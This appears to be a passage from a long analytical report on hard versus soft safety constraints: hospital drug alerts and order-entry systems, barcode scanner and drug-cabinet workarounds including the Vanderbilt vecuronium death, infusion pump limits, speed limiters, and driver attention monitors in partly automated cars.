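| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Patients with an alert | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

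The adjusted odds ratio for reordering with the new alert was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), an 88% reduction in the odds. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but the share of alerts followed by a reorder roughly halved. The alert worked best in the first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

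The ten-minute measure is a little crude, so both methods may have kept more patients off the combination than the percentages suggest. A pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes could have changed the prescription without affecting the count. A clinician who stopped the antibiotic, as the alert instructed, and then reordered the warfarin would seem to count as a failure. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders with the new alert and 121 of the 128 without it.

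According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?*, the control group got an ordinary pop-up that was easy to override. Strom and Schinnar say it got the pharmacist's call, so the trial did not directly compare a hard stop with a soft one on the same screen.

### A softer alert that changed nothing

The same group tested a softer alert in a trial that began the same month. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied warfarin ordered with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a class that includes ibuprofen. The group assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard alert that needed no reply or a custom one that did.

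Requiring a reply made no measurable difference. Clinicians gave up the order after 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 standard ones (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the trial could have missed a modest reduction or a fairly large increase in such orders.

The firmness of the stop may not explain the whole gap between the 25% here and the 57% for the near-hard stop, because the drugs were different and doctors may have worried less about a painkiller. Still, the second trial suggests that requiring a reply isn't enough to make a clinician reconsider. In the expected-loss model from the first section, a soft stop like this adds the loss from the interruption and prevents few extra errors.

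### Whether the delays harmed anyone

Before the near-hard stop trial began, the university's ethics board doubted that it was right to withhold the new alert from half the clinicians, because the alert seemed certain to work. The board approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended consequences every month. In February 2007, six months into a planned seven, the board stopped the trial because of four patients whose orders the new alert had blocked.

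One patient got the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, should have been taking it to prevent infection but was not. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days.

Accounts differ on whether the alert harmed patients. The published paper, as quoted by Fierce Healthcare, reported "clinically important treatment delays" in four patients who needed immediate drug therapy. Penn Medicine said in its release that none of the four were harmed. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal's health blog that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare, and he told HealthExec that it had caused harm.

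Strom and Schinnar's later account helps reconcile these statements. Reviewers checked the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, so the release is right if harm means a recorded injury. Strom seems to have used the word more broadly, since he also told HealthExec that it was unethical for people not to get drugs they needed. The safest description is that the alert left four patients without necessary treatment, which is consistent with all the accounts.

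### What four delays can show

Delays affected four of the 52 patients in the new alert's group, or 7.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 19%). Strom and Schinnar do not report how many of the control group's 44 patients had delays. Even if none did, chance alone would put all four delays in the new alert's group about one time in 12, so these counts are weak evidence that the alert caused the delays. The case reviews are better evidence, because the investigators were looking for consequences that were likely or definitely related to the alert.

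According to HCPLive, Strom thought that clinicians had been distracted partway through prescribing and never phoned the pharmacy. This is plausible, because the software blocked the order automatically but a busy doctor had to remember to call to get it released. The alert's wording may also have contributed. It made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin, which was the missing drug in two of the four cases.

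The benefit is much harder to estimate, because the trial measured orders, not bleeds. If the alert kept an extra 44% of its 52 patients off the combination, in line with the difference in desired responses, that would be about 23 people. If one in 50 of them would otherwise have had a serious bleed (a risk invented for this example), the alert would have prevented about half a bleed.

A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to detect a fall in bleeding from 2% to 1%. According to Penn Medicine's release, some 300 patients a year receive both drugs at the two hospitals, so recruiting enough would take about 15 years. Strom and Schinnar accept that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

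The board's decision was still reasonable. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought the delay put those patients at greater risk than the combination would have, HCPLive reports. The pharmacists' phone calls also continued after the trial stopped, so patients kept some protection.

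Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, and only where no alternative exists. His example was an order of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A hard stop there would do very little harm, because hardly any such orders are correct. Warfarin with the antibiotic is a harder case, because the combination is usually a bad idea but some patients need it.

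### Hard stops in other hospitals

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 studies of hard stops and came to a more favourable view. Roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that measured health outcomes found an improvement, as did a similar share of those that measured process outcomes, such as whether clinicians followed a guideline.

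The successes included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic drug reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. But according to TechTarget's summary, only half the studies of patients' health found a benefit. The review's overall figure for health outcomes evidently also includes measures of how hospitals delivered care, such as the number of tests they ran. Reducing unnecessary scans is worthwhile, but it isn't a direct improvement in patients' health like a reduction in blood clots.

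Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops. Hard stops worked better in three, and the two worked equally well in the fourth, which concerned reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient. Only one study measured an effect on the delivery of care, the money saved by blocking duplicate laboratory tests. None compared how often patients were harmed.

Eleven of the 32 studies reported unintended consequences, but that count depends on how closely the researchers looked for them. The Pennsylvania team found its four delays because an ethics board required monthly checks. Researchers who tracked only blocked orders would have recorded the same alert as a success.

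Some of the consequences affected the records. When one hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could continue with a note, doctors avoided the template. Researchers in another study suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. Doctors often completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way they could, even when that produced contradictory notes. A false entry can be worse than a missing one, because the next clinician may believe it.

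Staff accepted hard stops more readily when the hospital had involved them in the design and revised it in response to complaints, or when the stops were rare. Powers and colleagues recommend involving users and searching carefully for harm.

### Order entry and children's deaths

A longer dispute concerns order entry as a whole. In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation* (2005), Han, Carcillo and colleagues studied 1,942 children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital for specialist care. The hospital introduced a commercial order-entry system over six days. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), and in the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjustment for other risks, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

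Two other children's hospitals had different results.

| Hospital | Patients | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All intensive-care patients | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle | Intensive-care patients transferred from elsewhere | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric patients | 1.01% | 0.72% |

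In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared mortality in the 13 months before and the 13 months after a Seattle hospital introduced computerized order entry. Neither fall in mortality was statistically significant. Only 284 of the 2,533 patients came from other hospitals, so the study could have missed a small rise in mortality in that group, but it would probably have detected a tripling of the odds.

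The Stanford figures are unadjusted monthly averages. After adjustment, mortality at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital fell by 20% (confidence interval 0.8% to 40%). Stanford Medicine (2010) reported this as about 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, stressed that it showed a correlation. Over the same period, the hospital also introduced rapid response teams, changed its intensive-care staffing and started a training programme for new nurses.

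The most convincing explanation for the Pittsburgh result is the other changes made along with the software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues pointed out in a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (2006), that staff could no longer send orders until the child was physically present and registered. This interlock probably makes sense for most admissions, since it ties each order to a patient who is there. But it also prevented staff from ordering drugs for a critically ill child who was still on the way from another hospital.

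The hospital also moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, and nurses and doctors worked further apart while orders were being written. Doctors spent longer entering orders, which left less time for the patient (Carr and First, 2014, *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*). At Stanford, by contrast, the time between an urgent order and the patient getting the drug fell by 20%. Time to treatment could therefore explain part of the difference between the two hospitals, although neither study isolated its effect.

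*Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* cites another explanation, that five months was too short for doctors in Pittsburgh to adapt to new routines. But Del Beccaro and colleagues also analysed Seattle's first five months separately and found no rise in deaths, so inexperience alone doesn't account for the deaths in Pittsburgh. A hospital that prepares carefully can apparently avoid the early danger.

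The Pittsburgh and Seattle studies also covered different patients. Before the change, transferred children in Seattle's intensive-care unit were more than three times as likely to die as those in the Pittsburgh study. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) includes comments from seven specialists, who judged the two studies "almost non-comparable".

Later evidence suggests that Pittsburgh was unusual. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* reviewed 54 studies of electronic records in hospitals and primary care. Deaths fell significantly in 23, rose significantly in two and showed no significant change in 29. Many hospitals change several things when they install a records system, so other changes may have contributed to the 23 decreases, as with the decrease Longhurst reported.

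### Fewer alerts instead of firmer ones

Much recent research aims to make alerts rarer and more relevant, so that clinicians have less reason to ignore them. MedGuard, a machine-learning system, learns which drugs usually go with which diagnoses and flags prescriptions that don't fit. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) found that MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that clinicians accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. An earlier system, MedAware, raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions in a hospital ward, and clinicians accepted 43%.

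These acceptance rates are much higher than those for most conventional alerts, but the MedGuard study had no control group. Accepting an alert could also mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription. That may be useful, but it is easier to agree to than a change of drug.

Better information about the patient can help without machine learning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some anti-inflammatory drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%, with no sign that the alerts were losing their effect over time.

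Nearly all the overrides were for patients who had taken an anti-inflammatory before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients and about 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, or may just have been renewing an old prescription. A hard stop would have blocked both kinds of order.

Evidence that filtering alerts protects patients is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found only single-site studies showing that hospitals could feasibly rank alerts by severity, require a reason for overriding serious ones, or use machine learning to suppress the rest. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, also from 2026, describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads doctors' notes on past reactions. It outperformed conventional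 allergy alerts, but the comparison used synthetic patients.

A filter can also suppress an alert about a dangerous order, and clinicians have no way of noticing this mistake. Because it won't show up in doctors' complaints, as false alarms do, a hospital would have to look for it by checking a sample of the orders that passed without an alert. Many hospitals may not evaluate the alerts they do show. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* reports that when researchers asked staff at Australian hospitals how well their alerts worked, two of the 17 who answered were positive, and none offered any evidence.

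## Barcode scanners, drug cabinets and infusion pumps

After a doctor orders a drug and a pharmacist checks the order, a nurse has to give the drug to the right patient. Between a quarter and a third of medication errors in adult hospital patients happen at this last stage. Staff are less likely to catch these errors than earlier ones, because usually nobody checks the dose after the nurse.

Hospitals have added three constraints to this part of the process. Suppose a doctor orders a morphine infusion. The nurse goes to an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised set of locked drawers on the ward, and opens the patient's profile, which lists the drugs a pharmacist has verified. Selecting morphine unlocks the drawer. At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and on the patient's wristband, and an alert goes off if they don't match the order. The nurse then programs an infusion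 pump, which compares the dose with a permitted range.

Nurses can take a drug from a drug cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, record a dose without scanning it, and dismiss many of an infusion pump's warnings.

### What scanning prevents

Poon and colleagues' *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) covers 14,041 doses observed at a teaching hospital that was introducing barcode scanning along with an electronic record of each patient's medicines. Nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, not counting doses given early or late. Errors that two clinicians judged could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Mistakes in copying orders into the medication record fell from 6.1% of orders to zero.

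This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and it measured potential harm rather than injuries. Still, the effect is large. If it held elsewhere, a group of hospitals giving 300,000 doses a month would avoid about 4,500 potentially harmful errors in that time.

Drug cabinets also seem to reduce errors. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which the error rate fell from 5% to 1% after a hospital installed them. The new procedures can also bring new risks, according to the review.

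### Fifteen ways around a scanner

A barcode scanner can catch an error only if the nurse uses it as intended. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses at five US hospitals used theirs. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. In the override records, nurses bypassed the drug scan for 10.3% of doses (31,772 of 307,698) and the patient scan 4.2% of the time.

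Seven of the workarounds skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another, nurses recorded a dose as given before the patient had taken it. In the remaining seven, nurses did something the procedure did not allow. Some stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and carts, or wore them on their sleeves. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in the dose, so they would miss a packet of the wrong strength.

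An override shows up in the records as a missed check, but scanning a copied wristband in the supply room looks the same as a proper check. The 10.3% therefore leaves out some workarounds, and a hospital that judged its wards by their scanning rates could mistake a bad ward for a good one.

Most of the causes were practical. Missing or unreadable wristbands, which patients had chewed, soaked or cut off, accounted for 3,631 of the 6,035 patient-scan overrides. Dead batteries and other equipment failures accounted for 1,334. Some batteries kept failing, so staff left them all on charge, which made them fail sooner. One hospital group eventually replaced every battery. In isolation rooms, staff used plastic bags to protect scanners from contamination, but the bags could interfere with scanning.

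Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms. Nurses took the scanner in and left the cart in the corridor, so they could not see its warning if they had the wrong patient. The pharmacy sometimes sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg dose, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. The nurse had to override this false block to give the correct dose.

These records can't rule out carelessness. Nurses entered the reasons themselves, and few would admit to not bothering to scan properly. For 77% of the drug-scan overrides, the only reason they gave was that the barcode would not scan, which could mean a torn label or one half-hearted attempt. Koppel and colleagues also describe habits that faulty equipment doesn't explain, such as a second nurse confirming a high-risk drug without looking at it.

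But the observations and interviews support the practical explanation for many workarounds. Nurses would have had little reason to make duplicate wristbands if the real ones had been easy to scan. Carelessness also doesn't explain well why a nurse would decide not to wake a sleeping patient, or would give an urgent drug before the order had reached the system. The researchers inferred the possible errors from the checks that nurses had missed, and did not measure how often workarounds harmed patients.

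Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes an observational study that found these problems still widespread. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies in Drug*, reviewed qualitative research and found familiar barriers, including unreadable codes and lost connections. Workarounds extend beyond scanners, and *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* found research on them in order entry, electronic records and pumps. In one study, nurses avoided reporting errors by changing what they counted as an error.

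### Limits on the pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, so one wrong digit can give the patient ten times the intended dose. To prevent this, hospitals load their pumps with a drug library, a list of drugs with standard concentrations and dose limits. *Centralized Pump Monitoring System* explains that a hospital can set different limits for different wards or groups of patients. The pump only warns the nurse if a dose is outside a soft limit, but if it is outside a hard limit, the nurse has to change the dose or program the pump in basic mode, where the library's limits do not apply.

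*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Nurses ran about 4% of them in basic mode, without the drug library, though at one institution they ran 27% this way. When nurses used the library, the pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Average override rate | Alerts counted as "good catches" |
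| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Cannot be overridden | 289,650 |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Hard limits produced the fewest alerts but 68% of the good catches, meaning alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump. Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, whether or not the original dose was wrong, so the 68% is weaker evidence for hard limits than it seems. The data also don't show how many nurses responded to a hard limit by switching to basic mode.

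Nurses changed the infusion after about one in 16 soft-limit alerts and one in 46 alerts about a change in rate. Many of the overrides were probably correct, since nurses often raise a rate deliberately when a patient needs more of a drug. But the alerts led to about 136,000 changes, some of which may have prevented serious overdoses, though the records do not include enough about the patients to tell.

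Institutions that used the library for at least 95% of infusions had about the same override rates as the others. A hospital can therefore meet the usual target for library use while its nurses dismiss nearly every warning. Employees of Baxter, which sells infusion pumps, wrote the paper. The data come from one type of pump between 2014 and 2020, so newer pumps may do better.

Dose limits also depend on what the nurse enters. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a 2026 expert panel report, notes that the user has to program the pump correctly and connect it to the right patient. If the nurse hangs the wrong drug but programs a normal dose of the right one, the dose limits will not catch the mistake.

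### A death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville overrode the controls on a drug cabinet in one department to take out a drug, then gave it in another department, which had no barcode scanner. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that collects reports of medication errors, used a federal investigation to reconstruct the events in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular Blocker Event* (2019).

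Charlene Murphey, 75, was in hospital with a brain bleed. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her before a scan. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist verified the order. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was training a new colleague and on her way to another job when she agreed to give the drug.

Vaught typed "VE", for Versed, into the cabinet under Murphey's profile and got no results, because the cabinet was searching by generic name and Versed's generic name is midazolam. She switched to override, which gave her access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. She chose the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

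The profile had wrongly blocked the drug her patient needed because the names did not match. To get around the block, she had to leave the list of verified drugs, which would have kept vecuronium out of her results.

A red box on the screen warned that the drug should have a STAT (urgent) order, which gave the nurse no reason to think she had the wrong drug. Vanderbilt listed paralysing drugs as high-alert medicines, but the cabinet had no special precautions for taking one out by override. It did not require the nurse to give a reason, get a second person to check, or confirm that the patient was on a ventilator.

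Vaught had other chances to notice the error. Vecuronium comes as a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front, and she missed or misunderstood a warning on the cap that the drug was a paralysing agent. A bedside scan would probably have caught the mismatch, but the radiology department had no scanners.

Vaught injected the drug and left without monitoring Murphey. A technician could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. After about half an hour, a hospital transporter found her unresponsive, and she died the next day.

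### When everyone overrides

Overrides were routine at Vanderbilt. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) reports that nurses had used them to get almost two dozen medicines for Murphey in the days before her death. Vaught told the state nursing board that she and her colleagues overrode the cabinets every day and could not get a bag of fluids any other way. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she blamed delays caused by a new records system. A former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution agreed that all the nurses had faced delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them.

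According to Advisory Board (2022), the hospital's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, testified that the technical problems had been fixed some weeks before the death. If so, the habit of overriding continued after the reason for it was gone. Each override that ends well makes the next one seem more ordinary, which is consistent with Rasmussen's model of drift.

An override is a weaker warning of a mistake when nurses use overrides routinely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one in every 10,000 drugs nurses take from a cabinet is the wrong one, and that they get half of those wrong drugs by override. If nurses save overrides for emergencies and use them for 1% of correct drugs, about one override in 200 is a mistake. That is often enough for a careful nurse to stop and read the label at every override. If nurses use overrides for 40% of correct drugs, only about one override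 in 8,000 is a mistake.

The number of wrong drugs is the same in both cases, but in the second an override is little use as a warning. It doesn't alarm the nurse, a colleague nearby has no reason to ask about it, and a pharmacist reading the log the next day can't tell which override matters.

### The nurse on trial

In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She had already lost her nursing licence, and she received three years' probation (Taylor, 2023, *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*).

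Prosecutors called the override reckless and based the homicide charge partly on it, but they also had evidence that did not depend on it. Vaught had not read the name on the vial, had not questioned why a drug that should be a liquid was a powder, and had left the patient unmonitored. "There were multiple chances for RaDonda Vaught to just pay attention," said Chad Jackson, an assistant district attorney. A nurse can read a label even when the cabinet works badly, and Vaught accepted that the death was her fault, though not hers alone.

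ISMP argued that recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and that Vaught probably saw no serious risk in a step her colleagues took every day. It had received reports of very similar mistakes at other hospitals, including nurses who typed "VE" for Versed and got vecuronium. A year before Murphey's death, it had also published advice on storing paralysing drugs safely. It argued that the prosecution ignored the failures that had let a nurse bring up such a drug by typing two letters.

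The jury may have accepted part of this argument, since it rejected the more serious charge of reckless homicide. Overrides were routine, so using one was hardly a departure from normal practice. That weakens the case for recklessness, but it does much less to excuse not reading the label.

The state's treatment of the hospital is harder to defend. A state investigator testified that health officials thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the hospital received no punishment. According to KFF Health News, the hospital did not report the error to regulators as the law required and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. The authorities learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip. Vaught had admitted her mistake at once, and prosecutors used her admissions against her.

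Patient-safety groups fear that other nurses will now hide their mistakes. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* argues that criminal charges discourage people from reporting errors and do not prevent them. ISMP also expects less reporting, especially of overrides that harm nobody and are easy to hide. Neither group gives figures on whether reporting fell after the verdict, so this is a prediction, though a believable one. If it is right, hospitals will lose reports they could use to learn which overrides are dangerous.

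### Making overrides rare again

The most direct remedy is to remove the false block. ISMP wants cabinets to search brand and generic names together, which would probably have spared Vaught the override. It also wants cabinets to require users to type more letters of a drug's name. In 2020, at least one manufacturer let hospitals require five letters for a search by override. In Murphey's case, three would have been enough, because "VER" does not match vecuronium.

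Hospitals have also moved paralysing drugs into sealed kits, wrapped the vials in red warnings and introduced scanning in radiology. ISMP does not recommend banning overrides for these drugs, because doctors may need them immediately to put a breathing tube into a patient, and a false block could be fatal, as with a hard stop on an urgent prescription. It recommends instead that the nurse confirm the patient is, or soon will be, on a ventilator, and that a second person check certain drugs at the cabinet.

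If hospitals added such prompts to every drug, nurses would probably dismiss them as readily as they dismiss pump alerts. ISMP therefore wants hospitals to allow overrides for only a handful of medicines and to check each day's overrides for any that lacked a good reason. Daily checks are practical only if there are few overrides, but in the month that Koppel and colleagues examined, nurses at four hospitals overrode the drug scan about 1,000 times a day.

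## Speed limiters and attention monitors in cars

Private motorists train far less than nurses or pilots, and many break the speed limit on purpose. Nobody reviews their driving afterward the way a hospital can review its nurses' overrides. Constraints in cars therefore have to work on people who may not want them. Some constraints hold the driver to the speed limit, and others check that the driver is still watching the road while the car steers itself.

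### Three forms of speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance uses satellite positioning and a digital map to determine the local speed limit. The advisory form displays the limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. The overridable form, which researchers call voluntary, is a soft stop that holds the car to the limit unless the driver overrides it. The mandatory form is a hard stop that the driver cannot override.

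*Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes British trials of speed limiters that drivers could override. Seventy-nine drivers each used an adapted Skoda for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last.

*Final Report* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes how the speed limiter worked. Once the car reached 90% of the speed limit, a computer calculated how much throttle would hold the car at the limit. It sent the engine either that amount or the amount the driver was asking for, whichever was smaller. If the car still went more than 2% over the limit, the system braked gently. The driver could override the limiter by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. It came back on when the car slowed to below the limit or entered a new speed zone.

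That automatic return probably mattered. In an earlier British project, drivers had to switch the limiter back on at every change of speed limit, and they complied less as they got used to the car. This is weak evidence, since the project observed each driver using the overridable version on only two drives, but it led the researchers to make "on" the default.

In the six-month trials, drivers covered significantly less distance above the limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. On 60 mph roads they had rarely been speeding anyway. The limiter cut the highest speeds most and hardly changed how fast people drove below the limit. Lai and Carsten, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, add that speeds varied less, which should also help prevent accidents. Most of the effect disappeared in the final month, even though drivers then reported a weaker intention to speed than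 at the start.

### Who overrode the limiter

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports that drivers overrode the speed limiter most on 70 mph roads, for 16.3% of the distance. The figure was 13.3% on 20 mph roads, though only about half the drivers ever drove on one, 8.1% on 30 mph roads and 1.3% on 60 mph roads. Drivers also overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience, and the researchers found no consistent point at which this increase levelled off.

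Men overrode the speed limiter more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones. Men and younger drivers also sped more to begin with. Drivers who had said in a questionnaire that they intended to speed overrode it more than the rest. Lai and colleagues concluded that there was a general tendency for "those who need it most to use it least".

A soft stop works best on people who would mostly have obeyed anyway, which is a strong argument for a hard limit. But drivers who said they intended to speed overrode the limiter more than other drivers only on 70 mph roads. On 30 mph roads, where Carsten and colleagues expected speed assistance to prevent the most accidents, the two groups overrode it about equally. Overriding differed by age and sex on both kinds of road.

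### What each form might prevent

The trials were too small to measure the effect on crashes directly. In *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2008) instead estimated it from the changes in speed, using known relationships between speed and accidents. The table shows their forecasts for Britain. The first column of figures is for every vehicle having the system, and the second is for a gradual introduction.

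| Form | Fall in injury accidents, all vehicles fitted | Fall in fatal accidents, 2010 to 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | 2.7% | 9% |
| Overridable | 12.0% | 25% |
| Mandatory | 28.9% | 44% |

Carsten and Tate (2005) had earlier forecast, in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, that a simple mandatory system on all vehicles would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones. The two estimates for injury accidents differ by almost half, which suggests how much they depend on the model used.

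The large gap between the overridable and mandatory forms may arise partly because people override a speed limiter mainly to speed. Weighting the override rates by the distance driven on each type of road suggests that drivers overrode the limiter for only about 9% of the distance, but that 9% would contain a large share of the remaining danger. The modelling may also explain part of the gap. In a related forecast, Carsten and colleagues assumed that removing the override would make every vehicle obey the limit fully, whereas the trial cars could slightly exceed it even with the limiter engaged.

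The figure for advisory systems is the least certain, because the British trials did not test them in cars. The researchers instead adjusted their own results using a French trial that had compared advisory and overridable systems.

### Overtaking and wrong maps

The usual objection to mandatory speed limiters is that drivers sometimes need a burst of speed. Carsten and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where 26 drivers followed slow cars along a rural road. With an overridable limiter, the drivers overtook as often as with no limiter, because they switched it off to pass. With a mandatory limiter, they attempted almost half as many overtakes and completed 59% fewer.

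Drivers who did overtake with the mandatory limiter took more risks. They ran more often into the hatched area where the overtaking lane ended, stayed there about a second longer and showed some signs of cutting in more sharply. But if attempts halve, the total risk rises only if each one becomes more than twice as dangerous. The simulator measured closeness and lane position rather than crashes, so the results can't show whether the danger doubled. They do show that a hard limit could make each manoeuvre riskier but still reduce the total risk of overtaking.

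Map errors may be the better objection. In the trials, the system could identify a speed limit for 96.6% of the distance. The rest included car parks, private roads and areas outside the map, where it displayed two question marks. The 96.6% figure does not measure whether the mapped limits were correct. If the map gave 30 mph for a stretch of motorway, a mandatory limiter would wrongly slow the car in fast traffic, and the driver could not override it. With an override, the same mistake would be a nuisance. The argument over hard and soft limits in aircraft is similar, but new signs and roadworks can make a speed map out of date, whereas the physics of flight does not change.

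The European Union's General Safety Regulation has required speed assistance on all new cars since July 2024, but drivers must be able to override it and can switch it off until they next start the car. Manufacturers may choose a system that limits the car's speed, pushes back through the pedal, or only warns the driver with a sound or vibration. A system that only beeps is close to the advisory form. In the British forecast, that form had less than a quarter of the overridable limiter's effect on injury accidents. Comparing crash rates between new cars with different kinds of feedback would test that forecast directly.

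A mandatory rule might be less unpopular than politicians fear. After using the limiter, 56% of the British drivers approved of making everyone use one, and 54% would have accepted one they could override in their own car. But they had volunteered for the trial, and those who intended to speed liked the system least.

### How a car decides that its driver is inattentive

Partly automated cars stay in their lane and keep a set distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so manufacturers add monitors to keep drivers attentive.

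Some cars monitor a driver's attention by measuring torque (the turning force on the steering wheel), sensing touch on the wheel, or tracking the driver's eyes or head with a camera. None of these methods measures attention directly. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about work, and an attentive driver can hold the wheel too lightly for a torque sensor to detect.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied Tesla's Autopilot in cars that used torque on the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands. The first warning was silent. A picture of two hands on a wheel appeared with a request to turn it slightly, and a blue light flashed. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one tone, then two. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost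 access to Autopilot's steering for the rest of the drive, which engineers call a lockout. Sometimes the system skipped stages, and three times it went straight from the silent warning to the last stage.

Each warning is a soft stop that the driver can clear with a nudge. The lockout is a hard stop that lasts until the next trip, but it blocks only the automation, so the driver can still drive home.

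### Learning the timing

Mueller works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. She and her colleagues, many of them at MIT, lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, 98% of which ended at the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
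| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. By the fourth week, they spent more of the time around the silent warnings looking away from the road and doing other things, and they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a release reproduced by a state transport agency, IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

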